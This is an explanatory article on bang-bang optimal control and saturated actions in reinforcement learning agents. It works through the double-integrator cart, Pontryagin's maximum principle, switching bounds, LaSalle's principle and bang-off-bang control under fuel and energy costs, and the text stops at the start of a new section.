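# Bang-bang optimal control and saturated actions in reinforcement learning agents

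## Controlling a system with limited actions: the basic ideas

Bang-bang control always acts at one of its limits and switches between them, such as full power one way and then full power the other. Optimal control theory is the mathematics of how best to steer a system over time. In the 1950s and 1960s, its founders proved that bang-bang control is often the best option, especially when the aim is to finish as soon as possible. Decades later, people training simulated robots by trial and error noticed that their agents, though free to pick any action within a range, kept picking the ends of it. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a phenomenon that practitioners already knew informally and had mostly tried to suppress. Whether the agents do it for the reason the mathematicians found is a harder question, and answering it requires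 some vocabulary.

### A cart with a weak motor

A cart on a level, frictionless track starts one metre short of a mark and must come to rest at it. The cart weighs one kilogram and its motor can push with at most one newton in either direction, so its acceleration never exceeds one metre per second squared. Engineers call this system the double integrator, because integrating the force twice gives the position. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes it as a brick on ice. Burachik, Caldwell and colleagues (2026), in *Best Approximation Optimal Control for Infeasible Double Integrator and Douglas–Rachford Algorithm*, call it simple but rich enough to illustrate many concepts in the field, which is why it appears in so many textbooks.

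The cart's *state* is s = (x, v), where x is its position measured from the mark and v is its velocity. The cart starts at x = −1. The state contains everything about the present that matters for the future. The *action* a is the motor's push as a fraction of its maximum, and the *action limits* are |a| ≤ 1. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes, which here is dx/dt = v and dv/dt = a.

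A more general way to write such a rule is

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a.

The term f(s) is the drift, or how the state changes with the motor off, and g(s) is the effect of one unit of push. For the cart, f(s) = (v, 0) and g(s) = (0, 1). Dynamics of this form are called *control-affine* because the action enters linearly, so doubling the push doubles its contribution. The drift can be nonlinear, so the cart would still be control-affine with air drag that grows with the square of its speed. A boat that moves at constant speed, with its heading angle as the action, is not control-affine, because its sideways motion depends on the sine of that angle. Motor torques at a robot's joints enter linearly, so the class covers much of robotics.

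We still need an *objective*, a number for comparing different ways of driving the cart. Seyde and colleagues write it as the integral over time of r(s) − c(a), where r(s) is the reward for being in state s and c(a) is the cost of taking action a. If we want the cart to reach the mark as quickly as possible, we can set r to −1 until the cart stands at the mark, and set c to zero so that electricity and gearbox wear don't count. The shortest trip then has the largest total.

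Romano and Curti (2019) derive the fastest control in *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator*. The motor pushes forwards at full force for one second, in which the cart covers half a metre and reaches a speed of one metre per second. It then pushes backwards at full force for one second, and the cart comes to rest on the mark. The trip takes two seconds, compared with 2.83 seconds at half force and about 2.51 seconds when the force varies smoothly over one period of a sine wave with the same peak. The general reason full force is fastest comes from Pontryagin's maximum principle, which turns the search for the best trajectory into a separate choice of the best action at each moment.

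People who worry about powerful optimizers recognise this pattern. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often drive the rest to extreme values. According to the Alignment Forum article *edge instantiation*, the highest-scoring solution for most objectives one might write down lies at some weird edge of what is possible. For bang-bang control, one can work out on paper when the optimum lies at an extreme and when it does not.

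### A plan in advance, or a rule that reads the state

There are two ways to write the cart's solution. One is as a function of time, with a = +1 until t = 1 and then a = −1 until t = 2. This is a plan, or open-loop control, and it needs a clock but no sensors.

The other is a *feedback policy*, a rule that takes the current state and returns an action. For the cart, compute

F(x, v) = x + v|v|/2.

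The controller pushes forwards at full force when F is negative and backwards at full force when F is positive. The states where F = 0 form the *switching curve*. If the cart starts braking at full force from any of these states, it stops exactly on the mark. At the halfway point, x = −½ and v = 1, so F is zero and braking begins. The online text *Time-optimal control* implements this policy in a short piece of code that takes position and velocity and returns the upper or lower limit, returning zero only when the cart is already at rest on the mark.

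As long as nothing goes wrong, the plan and the policy produce the same pushes. Suppose the cart was already rolling towards the mark at 0.2 metres per second at the start and nobody noticed. The plan pushes for a second, brakes for a second, and leaves the cart 0.4 metres beyond the mark, still rolling at 0.2 metres per second. The feedback policy starts to brake after about 0.81 seconds and stops the cart on the mark after 1.82 seconds. However, the policy requires someone to measure the state continually and to know the right action for every state the cart might get into, whereas the plan needs only one schedule. Romano and Curti's solution holds for any starting state, so it also supplies the feedback policy.

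The agents in the rest of this subject use feedback policies. The difference is that nobody derived them.

### Learning a policy from reward

Unlike the cart, a simulated dog has long equations of motion, and f and g are not known. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error instead of deriving the control from equations. At each time step, it acts, observes the next state, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior. In the walking simulation used in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the controller picks a new action 250 times a second.

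The *policy* here is usually a probability distribution over actions given the state, π(a|s), with a neural network to compute it. The *reward* R is the number that arrives after each step; one obtains it from the continuous objective by adding up r(s) − c(a) over the length of the step. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from now on,

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training tries to raise the expected return. The discount matters more than it seems to. He and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and at 250 steps a second those 100 steps last 0.4 seconds.

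The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Many algorithms train two networks, an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q, or the simpler value of a state before any action, from the rewards observed so far. Some methods use the critic to check whether an action turned out better than expected. Others use the slope of the estimated Q with respect to the action to shift the actor's output in the direction that increases the estimate. Both approaches improve the actor using the critic's estimates, which can be wrong.

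Three algorithms come up again and again in this literature:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns from fresh trials of the current policy and restrains how far a single update can move it.
- Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) reuses stored trials and adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random.
- Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO) also reuses stored trials, and fits the policy to sampled actions with more weight on those of higher estimated value.

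Most of the experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, or the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks that range from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a simulated dog stand by controlling 38 action components.

### How a network's output meets the limits

A neural network can output any number, but a motor can only follow commands within a limited range. Usually, the network outputs a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ, and the agent samples u from the Gaussian with those parameters, then forces u into the allowed range.

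Clipping is a simple way to keep sampled actions within an actuator's limits. It leaves a sample inside the limits unchanged and replaces a sample outside them with the nearest limit. With limits of −1 and 1, clipping a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 puts about 32% of actions exactly on a limit, even though the mean is in the middle of the range. The alternative is to pass each sample u through the hyperbolic tangent, a = tanh(u), an S-shaped function that maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1. Scaling and shifting the result fits it to an actuator with a different range, as in *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026).

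The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) never reaches its limits, but it flattens early. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) gives tanh(3) as about 0.995 and tanh(4) as about 0.999, so two quite different network outputs produce almost the same action. The choice between clipping and tanh also affects learning. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) points out that clipping removes the gradient for any sample beyond the limit. Tanh keeps some of that gradient.

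Because the approach to the limit is so flat, "at the limit" has to mean "within a stated margin of the limit". A *saturated action* is one within that margin, and *near-boundary occupancy* is the share of executed actions that are saturated. He and colleagues mostly use a margin of 5% of the action range. For a range from −1 to 1, this means |a| ≥ 0.9, or |u| above about 1.47. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts actions with |a| > 0.95, which requires |u| above about 1.83. The two papers' saturation percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

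Even under one margin, the share of saturated action components in *Direction-Conditioned Policies* ranged from 0.7% to 92.3%. Both extremes came from the same task, a simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze, under two different learning methods, so the task alone does not determine how much an agent saturates. The runs were deterministic, without sampling noise, and used three training seeds for each method.

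### Saturation, switching and jitter

People use "bang-bang" loosely for at least three properties of an action signal: saturation, switching between limits, and *jitter*, which is rapid, repeated change of action from step to step, whatever its size. A motor that holds full force against a heavy door is saturated but steady. The cart's motor is saturated throughout and switches between its limits once in two seconds. A motor that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 at every step jitters, but it never saturates or switches between its limits.

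Simple arithmetic on four signals, each 100 steps long, separates them:

| Action signal | Share of steps at a limit | Jumps between limits | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at +1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| +1 for 50 steps, then −1 for 50 (the cart) | 100% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Alternating +0.1 and −0.1 | 0% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Alternating +1 and −1 | 100% | 99 | 2 |

When most engineers hear that a controller is bang-bang, they fear only the last of these signals, but some common evidence does not distinguish it from the cart's signal. For example, Seyde and colleagues sorted the actions of trained MPO agents over 1,000 steps into 11 bins, and in several tasks found them concentrated at the two ends. That is good evidence of saturation, but a histogram does not record the order of the actions, so the second and fourth signals in the table have identical histograms.

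The remedies differ too. An *action cost*, which penalizes a², subtracts 1 per step from the reward of the motor that holds full force and only 0.01 from that of the motor that trembles. A *rate penalty*, which penalizes the squared change in action between steps, subtracts nothing from the first and 0.04 per step from the second. Seyde and colleagues tried the two penalties separately and together. For the rate penalty, they had to add the previous action to the state, because the penalty depends on that action and the policy would otherwise have no access to it.

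Running a policy in discrete time steps can also cause jitter. The cart's feedback policy is optimal in continuous time, where it switches only once. When a computer runs it in discrete steps, the cart will generally miss the switching curve slightly, arrive slightly off target, and then receive full pushes in alternating directions every few steps. At 250 steps a second, a motor that alternates between +1 and −1 can move a one-kilogram cart back and forth by as little as four thousandths of a millimetre, so an objective based only on position barely penalises the jitter. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the bodies of simulated robots similarly act as a low-pass filter, smoothing out abrupt inputs, but a real gearbox still undergoes every reversal.

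## Why Pontryagin's principle gives extreme, switching controls

Most people can guess that the cart should push hard and then brake hard, but the general theory began with an aircraft problem whose solution can't be guessed. In the spring of 1955, two Air Force colonels visited the Steklov Mathematical Institute in Moscow and asked Lev Pontryagin, a leading topologist who had recently turned to applied mathematics, about the best manoeuvres for an aircraft. The problem had five state variables and three actions. In *Discovery of the Maximum Principle in Optimal Control*, his former student Gamkrelidze (2003) recalls that two of the actions were bounded and entered the equations linearly, so it was clear from the beginning that classical methods could not find them.

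To maximize a smooth function, one sets its slope to zero. If the objective is linear in the action, the slope is the same for every action, so setting it to zero gives an equation that does not contain the action. Pontryagin's first set of conditions, which he worked out over three sleepless nights, had this weakness because he assumed that an action could always move a little in either direction. Several months later, he replaced the zero-slope condition with a maximum over all allowed actions, including the limits.

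Magnus Hestenes, an American mathematician at the RAND Corporation, had written down an early form of the same condition around 1950, also while working on fighter aircraft. According to *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control* (Pesch and Plail, 2012), Hestenes knew the classical theory so well that he kept its assumption that actions have no attainable limits, and so missed the case that mattered most to engineers.

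### The maximum principle

The maximum principle is a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory must satisfy. It uses an extra quantity, the *costate* p(t), which has one component for each state variable. Each component is a marginal value: the amount by which the total future reward would rise, per unit, if that state variable were slightly larger at time t. With the costate in hand, one can score an action by the *Hamiltonian*,

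H = r(s) − c(a) + pᵀ(f(s) + g(s)a).

The first two terms are the agent's immediate reward. The last term is the state's rate of change weighted by the costate, so it accounts for all of the action's effects on future reward.

The costate obeys its own differential equation. A small displacement of the state is worth the reward it adds over the next instant, plus the worth of whatever displacement it has grown into by the end of that instant. Written as an equation, this is

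dp/dt = −∂H/∂s = −∇r(s) − (∂f/∂s + a ∂g/∂s)ᵀp.

The maximum condition then picks the action. At every moment, apart from isolated instants, the optimal action a* satisfies

H(s, a*, p) = max H(s, a, p) over all a with |a| ≤ 1.

If the final time T is fixed and the final state is free, the costate satisfies p(T) = 0, because a change in the state at time T comes too late to affect the total reward. If the final state is prescribed, p(T) can take any value. If the final time is also free, H must equal zero along the whole optimal trajectory. When p is measured in current rather than initial value, discounting at a rate ρ adds a term ρp to the costate equation but doesn't change the rule for choosing the action.

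The maximum condition is easier to believe after trying to violate it. Take a supposedly optimal trajectory, and for a very short time ε replace its action a* with some other allowed action b. The immediate reward changes by −(c(b) − c(a*))ε. The state ends up displaced by g(s)(b − a*)ε, and the costate prices that displacement at pᵀg(s)(b − a*)ε. The two effects add up to

(H(s, b, p) − H(s, a*, p))ε.

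If this were positive for any b, the original trajectory would not be optimal. The replacement action b can be as far from a* as the limits permit, because it is applied so briefly that it disturbs the trajectory only slightly. Mathematicians call these brief replacements needle variations, and Gamkrelidze credits them to Vladimir Boltyanskii, another of Pontryagin's students. The full proof took about a year. It is harder than this sketch when the final state is prescribed, because one must combine several needle variations so that the trajectory still ends at that state.

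The general statement also allows a degenerate case in which the reward drops out of H, though this does not happen for the cart. *Conditions for Normality of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) studies when one can rule this case out.

### Why satisfying the principle is not enough

A walker on a line starts at s = 0, chooses a velocity a between −1 and 1, and collects the reward r(s) = 3s² + s³ for one second. Three strategies satisfy the maximum principle. Walking right at full speed collects 1.25. Walking left at full speed collects 0.75, and it satisfies the principle because, once the walker is left of 0, going further left raises the reward. Standing still collects nothing but also satisfies the principle, because the slope of r is zero at s = 0, so the costate is zero throughout and every action maximizes H.

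The principle compares a trajectory with nearby trajectories, so satisfying it doesn't rule out a better one in the opposite direction. Pontryagin's group at first wrongly presented the principle as sufficient for a locally optimal trajectory, in a 1956 announcement that Pesch and Plail quote. Gamkrelidze proved in 1957 and 1958 that the principle is both necessary and sufficient for linear problems, and Boltyanskii showed in 1958 that in general it is only necessary.

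A necessary condition is also useful only if an optimum exists. Daniel Liberzon's textbook on optimal control illustrates this with a deliberately flawed proof that 1 is the largest positive integer. The proof assumes that a largest integer N exists, then argues that N must be 1 because otherwise N² would be larger. The same problem can arise in control. Suppose a cart must travel one metre, and its speed must stay below one metre per second. The trip can take any time longer than one second, but not exactly one second, so there is no fastest trip. An action squashed through tanh has the same problem, since it can approach full force but never reach it. For linear systems whose controls can reach their limits, Liberzon proves that if any allowed control reaches the target, a fastest one exists.

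### The sign rule

Now suppose that actions are free, so c = 0. The Hamiltonian becomes

H = r(s) + pᵀf(s) + φa, where φ = pᵀg(s).

Only the last term contains the action. The *switching function* φ is the marginal value of pushing: g(s) is what one unit of push does to the state, and p is what that change is worth. For a fixed φ, the graph of φa against a is a straight line, and a straight line over an interval is highest at one of its ends. Therefore

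a* = sign(φ).

The optimal action is +1 when φ is positive and −1 when φ is negative, so it jumps from one limit to the other when φ changes sign.

The size of φ doesn't affect the optimal action, only its sign does. If φ = 0.001, half force adds 0.0005 to the Hamiltonian and full force adds 0.001. Full force is optimal despite the tiny difference because nothing in H penalizes the extra push. If φ = 1000, full force is still optimal. Multiplying the whole reward by a million multiplies the costate and the switching function by a million and leaves every action unchanged. *On the Asymptotic Switching Density in Time-Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Dalin, Ovseevich and Margaliot, 2026) uses this freedom to fix the length of the costate vector at 1. An observer can't infer from a saturated action that much is at stake, because full force can be optimal even when its benefit is almost negligible.

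The derivation needs both the dynamics and the reward to be linear in the action. A reward term b(s)a keeps the Hamiltonian linear and adds b(s) to φ. For the boat whose action is its heading angle, the Hamiltonian contains the sine and cosine of the angle and usually has its maximum at an intermediate heading. An action cost such as a² also makes the Hamiltonian nonlinear in the action, so the optimal action can depend on the size of φ as well as its sign.

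Bang-bang control also requires hard limits on the action, because without them φa has no maximum when φ is nonzero. Finally, φ must not stay at zero over an interval. On such an interval, called a *singular arc*, every action gives the same H, so the maximum condition alone doesn't determine the action. If φ is zero only for an instant, this doesn't matter, because the action at a single instant has no effect on the trajectory.

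With several actions, the shape of the limits also matters. If each motor has independent limits, each has its own switching function and follows its own sign rule. The set of allowed actions is then a box, and the optimal action is at a corner. For a simulated dog with 38 action components, the box has 2³⁸ corners, about 275 billion. For a spacecraft with one thruster that can swivel in any direction, the set of allowed actions is a ball. The optimal thrust is at full strength in the direction of the vector of switching functions. As long as that vector is not zero, the thruster can turn smoothly and stay saturated without jumping between opposite limits.

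### The minimum-time cart

For the cart, dx/dt = v and dv/dt = a, and the reward is −1 per second until it comes to rest at the mark. The Hamiltonian is

H = −1 + p₁v + p₂a.

The position x does not appear in H, so dp₁/dt = 0 and p₁ is constant. The velocity appears once, multiplied by p₁, so dp₂/dt = −p₁ and p₂ is linear in time. The motor acts only on the velocity, so φ = p₂.

The graph of p₂ over time is a straight line, so it crosses zero at most once unless p₂ is zero everywhere. If p₂ were zero everywhere, its slope −p₁ would also be zero, and H would equal −1. But H must be zero because the finishing time is free, so p₂ can't be zero everywhere. The fastest control therefore uses full force throughout and switches direction at most once, wherever the cart starts.

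It remains to find when it switches. Under full forward push, the cart moves along a curve x = v²/2 + C, for some constant C, and under full backward push along x = −v²/2 + C. These are parabolas in the plane of position and velocity. Only two half-parabolas arrive at the target, x = 0 and v = 0. A cart moving forwards must arrive along x = −v²/2 while pushing backwards, and a cart moving backwards must arrive along x = v²/2 while pushing forwards. Together, they form the switching curve

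x = −v|v|/2.

The feedback policy from the previous section switches on this curve, so the maximum principle yields that policy for every starting state. Liberzon points out that this is a lucky feature of the problem. In general, the maximum principle gives the action in terms of both the state and the costate, which makes it a plan, and it can be difficult to turn that plan into a rule that depends only on the state.

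For the cart that starts at rest one metre short of the mark, the forward path x = −1 + v²/2 meets the switching curve at v = 1 and x = −½, which gives the switch at t = 1 and the two-second trip described earlier. The condition H = 0 then fixes the costate, with p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 1 − t:

| Time t (s) | Position x (m) | Velocity v (m/s) | Switching function φ | Action a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
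| 0.5 | −0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | switch |
| 1.5 | −0.125 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The switching function falls steadily from 1 to −1, while the action takes only two values. The costate at the start measures how small changes in the cart's initial position and speed affect its arrival time. A cart that starts one centimetre closer to the mark arrives about a hundredth of a second sooner, and so does one that starts with a forward speed of one centimetre per second.

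The size of φ does not affect the best action, but it determines how much time a mistake adds. If the motor gives only half force for the first tenth of a second and the cart then continues optimally, the trip takes about 0.049 seconds longer. The same mistake in the last tenth of a second before the switch adds only about 0.003 seconds. The optimal path switches at the halfway point. Arriving there 1% too slow adds about 25 millionths of a second, but arriving 1% too fast adds about 0.21 seconds, because the cart can no longer stop in time and has to come back. The minimum time has a kink along the switching curve, so the costate there no longer gives a reliable marginal value in both directions.

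Small changes to the objective can remove the switch. In one of Liberzon's exercises, the goal is to hit the mark as fast as possible at any speed, which the book describes as slamming into a wall. The final velocity is free, so p₂ must be zero at the end. Because p₂ follows a straight line and reaches zero only at the end, it cannot change sign earlier, so the control pushes the cart forwards the whole way. Starting from rest, the cart arrives after about 1.41 seconds, moving at about 1.41 metres per second.

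One can also check the two-second trip without the maximum principle. Any control that moves the cart one metre from rest to rest in time T must satisfy

∫ a(t) dt = 0 and ∫ (T − t)a(t) dt = 1,

with both integrals running from 0 to T. Subtracting T/2 times the first equation from the second gives

∫ (T/2 − t)a(t) dt = 1.

Since |a| ≤ 1, the left side is at most ∫ |T/2 − t| dt = T²/4. So T²/4 ≥ 1 and T ≥ 2, and T = 2 is possible only if a is the sign of 1 − t. The weight in this integral is the switching function from the table.

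A geometric version of the same argument works for linear systems in any number of dimensions. The reachable set at time t consists of all states that some allowed control can reach at exactly time t. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Time-optimal control problem* explains that this set is convex for a linear system, and that the minimum time is the first moment at which it contains the target. At that moment the target lies on the set's boundary, so a plane can touch the set at the target with the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to this plane is the final costate. The fastest control must push as far as possible in that direction at every moment, which again gives the sign rule.

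### How many times the best control switches

Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1955) write in *On the "Bang-Bang" Control Problem* that engineers who built servomechanisms assumed by intuition that full force was fastest before anyone proved it. They credit partial proofs to several others, including D. W. Bushaw in his 1952 Princeton doctoral thesis. Their paper, published in a journal in 1956, covers linear systems that settle to rest when left alone. It proves that a fastest control exists with every component always at a limit, and bounds the number of switches.

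Consider a linear system with n state variables and one action,

ds/dt = As + ba,

where A is a constant matrix and b is a constant vector. The eigenvalues of A are the rates at which the system's natural motions grow or decay, and complex eigenvalues correspond to motions that oscillate. In a minimum-time problem the reward is constant until arrival, so the costate equation reduces to dp/dt = −Aᵀp, and the switching function is

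φ(t) = p(0)ᵀe^(−At)b.

If the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are real and distinct, this is a sum of n exponentials of the form kᵢe^(−λᵢt). Such a sum has at most n − 1 zeros, unless it vanishes identically. Bellman and colleagues mention a simple inductive proof but don't write it out. One version starts by multiplying the sum by e^(λ₁t), which turns one term into a constant without moving any zeros. Differentiating then removes the constant and leaves n − 1 exponentials. Between any two zeros of a smooth function its slope is zero somewhere, so the original sum has at most one more zero than this derivative. A single exponential has no zeros, so by induction a sum of n exponentials has at most n − 1.

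Bellman and colleagues also required the eigenvalues to be negative. The modern theorem, which Dalin and colleagues quote as well known, requires only that they be real. If the system is controllable, the fastest control then has at most n − 1 switches, however long the trip. The cart has two state variables and both eigenvalues are zero, so it gets one switch. A lift whose action is the rate of change of its acceleration has three state variables, and its fastest move from rest to rest has two switches. The action is full positive for the first quarter of the trip, full negative for the next half, and full positive for the last quarter. In an example outside vehicles, *Optimal control of uniformly heated granular fluids in linear response* (2021) applies the theorem to a system with two real eigenvalues and obtains at most one switch.

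The bound reduces the search from an action at every moment to an initial sign and at most n − 1 switching times. It also limits how often a real actuator has to reverse.

Oscillating systems have no such bound on the number of switches. For a one-kilogram mass on a spring with a stiffness of one newton per metre, driven by a motor that can exert at most one newton, the switching function is a sine wave that changes sign every π seconds. If the mass starts at rest ten metres from its target, the motor can remove two metres of amplitude in each half-swing, so the fastest control takes five half-swings, or about 15.7 seconds, and switches four times. From a hundred metres, it switches 49 times. *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) gives the general result that when every eigenvalue has a nonzero imaginary part, for any number N there is a starting state from which the fastest control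 switches more than N times. Dalin and colleagues extend this to systems that mix oscillating and non-oscillating motions, showing that if an oscillating motion dominates the switching function, the number of switches grows at least in proportion to the length of the trip. The rate they predict closely matches computed controls for a simplified aircraft model.

A controller that reverses often may be optimal, and for a system with real eigenvalues, one can check this by counting the reversals. For example, a cart that reverses its push thirty times on the way to its target is not following the fastest control, even if every push is at full force.

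### The condition that rules out singular arcs

All these results assume that φ does not vanish over an interval. For a linear system, a simple test guarantees this. The vectors

b, Ab, A²b, …, Aⁿ⁻¹b

must span the whole state space, which is the standard definition of *controllability* for a system with one action. Roughly, the motor must be able to influence every state variable, either directly or through the others. In the cart, b is a change in velocity and Ab is a change in position, so the pair spans the plane.

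The switching function of a linear system is so smooth that if it is zero over any interval, it and all its derivatives are zero at all times. Up to sign, those derivatives are pᵀAb, pᵀA²b and so on, so the costate p would be perpendicular to b, Ab, A²b and so on. If these vectors span the space, only p = 0 is perpendicular to all of them. The costate is never zero in a minimum-time problem, so the switching function cannot be zero over an interval.

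With several motors, the system has to pass this test for each motor separately. Liberzon calls this a strong assumption. For example, suppose two identical carts on separate tracks, each with its own motor, must both come to rest at their marks in the least time. The far cart has to travel one metre, which takes at least two seconds. The near cart has to travel a quarter of a metre, which takes at least one second, so it has time to spare. It could, for instance, use quarter force, pushing forwards for one second and backwards for one second. Its switching function is zero throughout, so the maximum principle places no restriction on its motor. Minimising the time requires saturated control only for the far cart, which determines the finishing time.

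### LaSalle's bang-bang principle

The near cart can use extreme actions, though it doesn't have to. If it pushes at full force forwards for 0.39 seconds, backwards for 0.61, forwards for 0.61 and backwards for 0.39, it comes to rest at its mark after exactly two seconds, just as it does at quarter force.

This is an instance of a separate theorem, the bang-bang principle, associated with Joseph LaSalle, who in 1959 extended the theory of fastest controls to linear systems whose coefficients change over time. For a linear system whose actions have independent limits, if any allowed control can reach a state in a given time, a control that uses only the limits can reach it in the same time. Liberzon notes that this holds without any controllability assumption, and for any set of allowed actions with flat sides and corners.

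LaSalle's principle is easy to confuse with the sign rule because both are called bang-bang. The sign rule describes what an optimal control must do, while LaSalle's principle covers only what extreme controls can do, whether or not they are optimal. If an agent trained with only full forward and full backward actions reaches its target, that alone is no evidence that full force was the best choice.

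Little is lost because fast switching between the extremes closely approximates any steady push in between. A motor that spends 75% of the time at +1 and 25% at −1 has an average push of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It can produce any average ā between −1 and 1 by spending a fraction (1 + ā)/2 of the time at +1. Engineers call this fraction the duty cycle. If a cart repeats the 75–25 pattern every hundredth of a second, its velocity stays within about 0.004 metres per second of that of a cart under a steady push of 0.5, and after one second it is about two millimetres ahead. Repeating the pattern ten times as fast makes both errors ten times smaller.

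Fast switching on its own only approximates a steady push, but LaSalle's principle guarantees that some switching control reaches exactly the same state at the chosen final time. The path in between can still differ, so the two controls are interchangeable only if the objective doesn't depend on the path. An objective that included passenger comfort, for example, would favor steady quarter force in the near cart.

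For nonlinear systems the exact match can fail, even when the action enters linearly. One of Liberzon's exercises has the dynamics dx₁/dt = a and dx₂/dt = x₁², starting from x₁ = x₂ = 0. With a = 0 the state stays where it is. If a can only be +1 or −1, x₁ has to move away from zero, so x₂ increases and can't come back down, because x₁² is never negative. Switching between +1 and −1 every hundredth of a second keeps x₂ down to about 0.00003 after one second, and faster switching makes it smaller still, but keeping x₂ at zero requires a = 0.

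## When the best control leaves the limits

The sign rule assumes that actions carry no penalty and that the switching function φ is never zero for more than an instant. When either assumption fails, the best action can lie strictly between the limits. A limit on how fast the action can change also keeps it from jumping between extremes, although its rate of change then follows the bang-bang pattern.

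### Charging for the action

Suppose a thruster burns fuel in proportion to its thrust, so that the action cost is c(a) = λ|a|, where λ is the price of fuel. The part of the Hamiltonian that contains the action is

φa − λ|a|.

For positive a this is a straight line with slope φ − λ, and for negative a it is a straight line with slope φ + λ. If φ is above λ, the graph rises all the way to a = 1. If φ is below −λ, it is highest at a = −1. Anywhere in between, it falls away on both sides of zero. Therefore

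a* = 1 if φ > λ, a* = 0 if |φ| < λ, and a* = −1 if φ < −λ.

This is *bang-off-bang* control. Each unit of thrust improves the objective by |φ| and adds a fuel penalty of λ, so the thruster fires at full strength when |φ| exceeds λ and otherwise stays off. Half thrust is never the only optimal choice. *Robust maximum hands-off optimal control* (2026) describes the middle range, where |φ| is less than λ, as a region where acting is not worthwhile.

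Now replace the cost with c(a) = ρa². The relevant part of the Hamiltonian, φa − ρa², is a parabola that opens downwards. Its slope is φ − 2ρa, which is zero at a = φ/(2ρ). If that value lies outside the limits, the nearest limit is best, so

a* = φ/(2ρ), clipped to the range from −1 to 1.

The two penalties differ most when the push is near zero. Under λ|a|, even the smallest push is penalized at λ per unit, so the motor should not push at all when φ is small. Under ρa², the penalty per unit is close to zero for a small push, so the motor should push at least a little whenever φ is not exactly zero.

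Seyde and colleagues derive the linear case with λ = 1 and correctly note that a quadratic cost generally leads to control that is not bang-bang. The control can still saturate, though. The best action is below full force only inside the band |φ| < 2ρ, where φ is the switching function. With ρ = 0.01, the best action is 5% of full force when φ is 0.001, and full force when φ is above 0.02. As ρ goes to zero, the band shrinks to nothing and the sign rule applies again. The scale of the reward now matters too, because multiplying the state reward by ten while leaving ρ alone has the same effect on the best action as dividing ρ by ten.

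The objective can also penalize both |a| and a². Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić (2014), in *Maximum Hands-Off Control*, do this for actuators that cannot move abruptly. With the cost λ|a| + ρa², the best action is zero while |φ| is below λ. Above λ, its magnitude grows in proportion to |φ| − λ until it reaches the limit at |φ| = λ + 2ρ. They prove that the resulting action is continuous in time, whereas bang-off-bang control jumps.

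### What one metre costs

For the cart from the earlier sections, a trip's fuel is ∫|a|dt and its energy is ∫a²dt. The fastest one-metre trip takes two seconds with |a| = 1 throughout, so its fuel and energy are both 2.

Suppose the cart has 2.5 seconds instead. The action cost doesn't depend on the state, so the costate equations are the same as before, and φ is still a straight line in time. To minimise fuel, the motor therefore pushes at full force for some time τ, coasts while φ passes from λ to −λ, and brakes at full force for τ. The top speed is τ and the distance is τ(2.5 − τ). Setting this equal to 1 gives τ = 0.5. The motor runs at full force for one second in total, so the fuel and the energy are both 1.0.

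No control uses less fuel. A cart with top speed V needs at least V of fuel to reach that speed and at least V more to stop. Since its acceleration never exceeds one, it covers at most V(2.5 − V) metres. To travel a metre, it therefore needs a top speed of at least 0.5, and so at least 1 unit of fuel.

To minimise energy, the action must be proportional to φ, so it is also a straight line in time. By symmetry it runs from A to −A:

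a(t) = A(1 − 2t/T).

Integrating twice gives a distance of AT²/6, so A = 6/2.5² = 0.96. The fuel is AT/2 = 1.2 and the energy is A²T/3 = 0.768. The action stays inside the limits, so it is not clipped.

| Control | Duration (s) | Fuel | Energy | Peak action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum fuel | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Minimum energy | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

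Allowing an extra half second halves the fuel needed. The control that minimizes fuel uses 30% more energy than necessary, and the one that minimizes energy uses 20% more fuel than necessary, so the better choice depends on whether the goal is to save fuel or energy.

With the duration fixed and no other reward, the size of ρ has no effect on the best control, because it only rescales the one quantity that matters. It does have an effect if the controller also chooses the duration, paying 1 per second plus ρa². The finishing time is then free, so H = 0. At the start the cart is at rest, and if the action is at its limit, H = 0 reads −1 − ρ + φ = 0. So φ starts at 1 + ρ and falls steadily to −(1 + ρ). The action is inside its limits only while |φ| < 2ρ, which is a share 2ρ/(1 + ρ) of the trip. The rest of the trip is saturated:

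| ρ | Share of the trip at a limit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 or more | 0% |

For ρ above 1, the peak action is 1/√ρ. With a small quadratic cost added to a problem like this one, the agent still applies full force most of the time, and the main change is that the sudden reversal in the middle becomes a ramp. With a linear cost, the same calculation gives a coasting share of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.1, the cart coasts for 9% of the trip and applies full force for the other 91%.

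### Staying off for as long as possible

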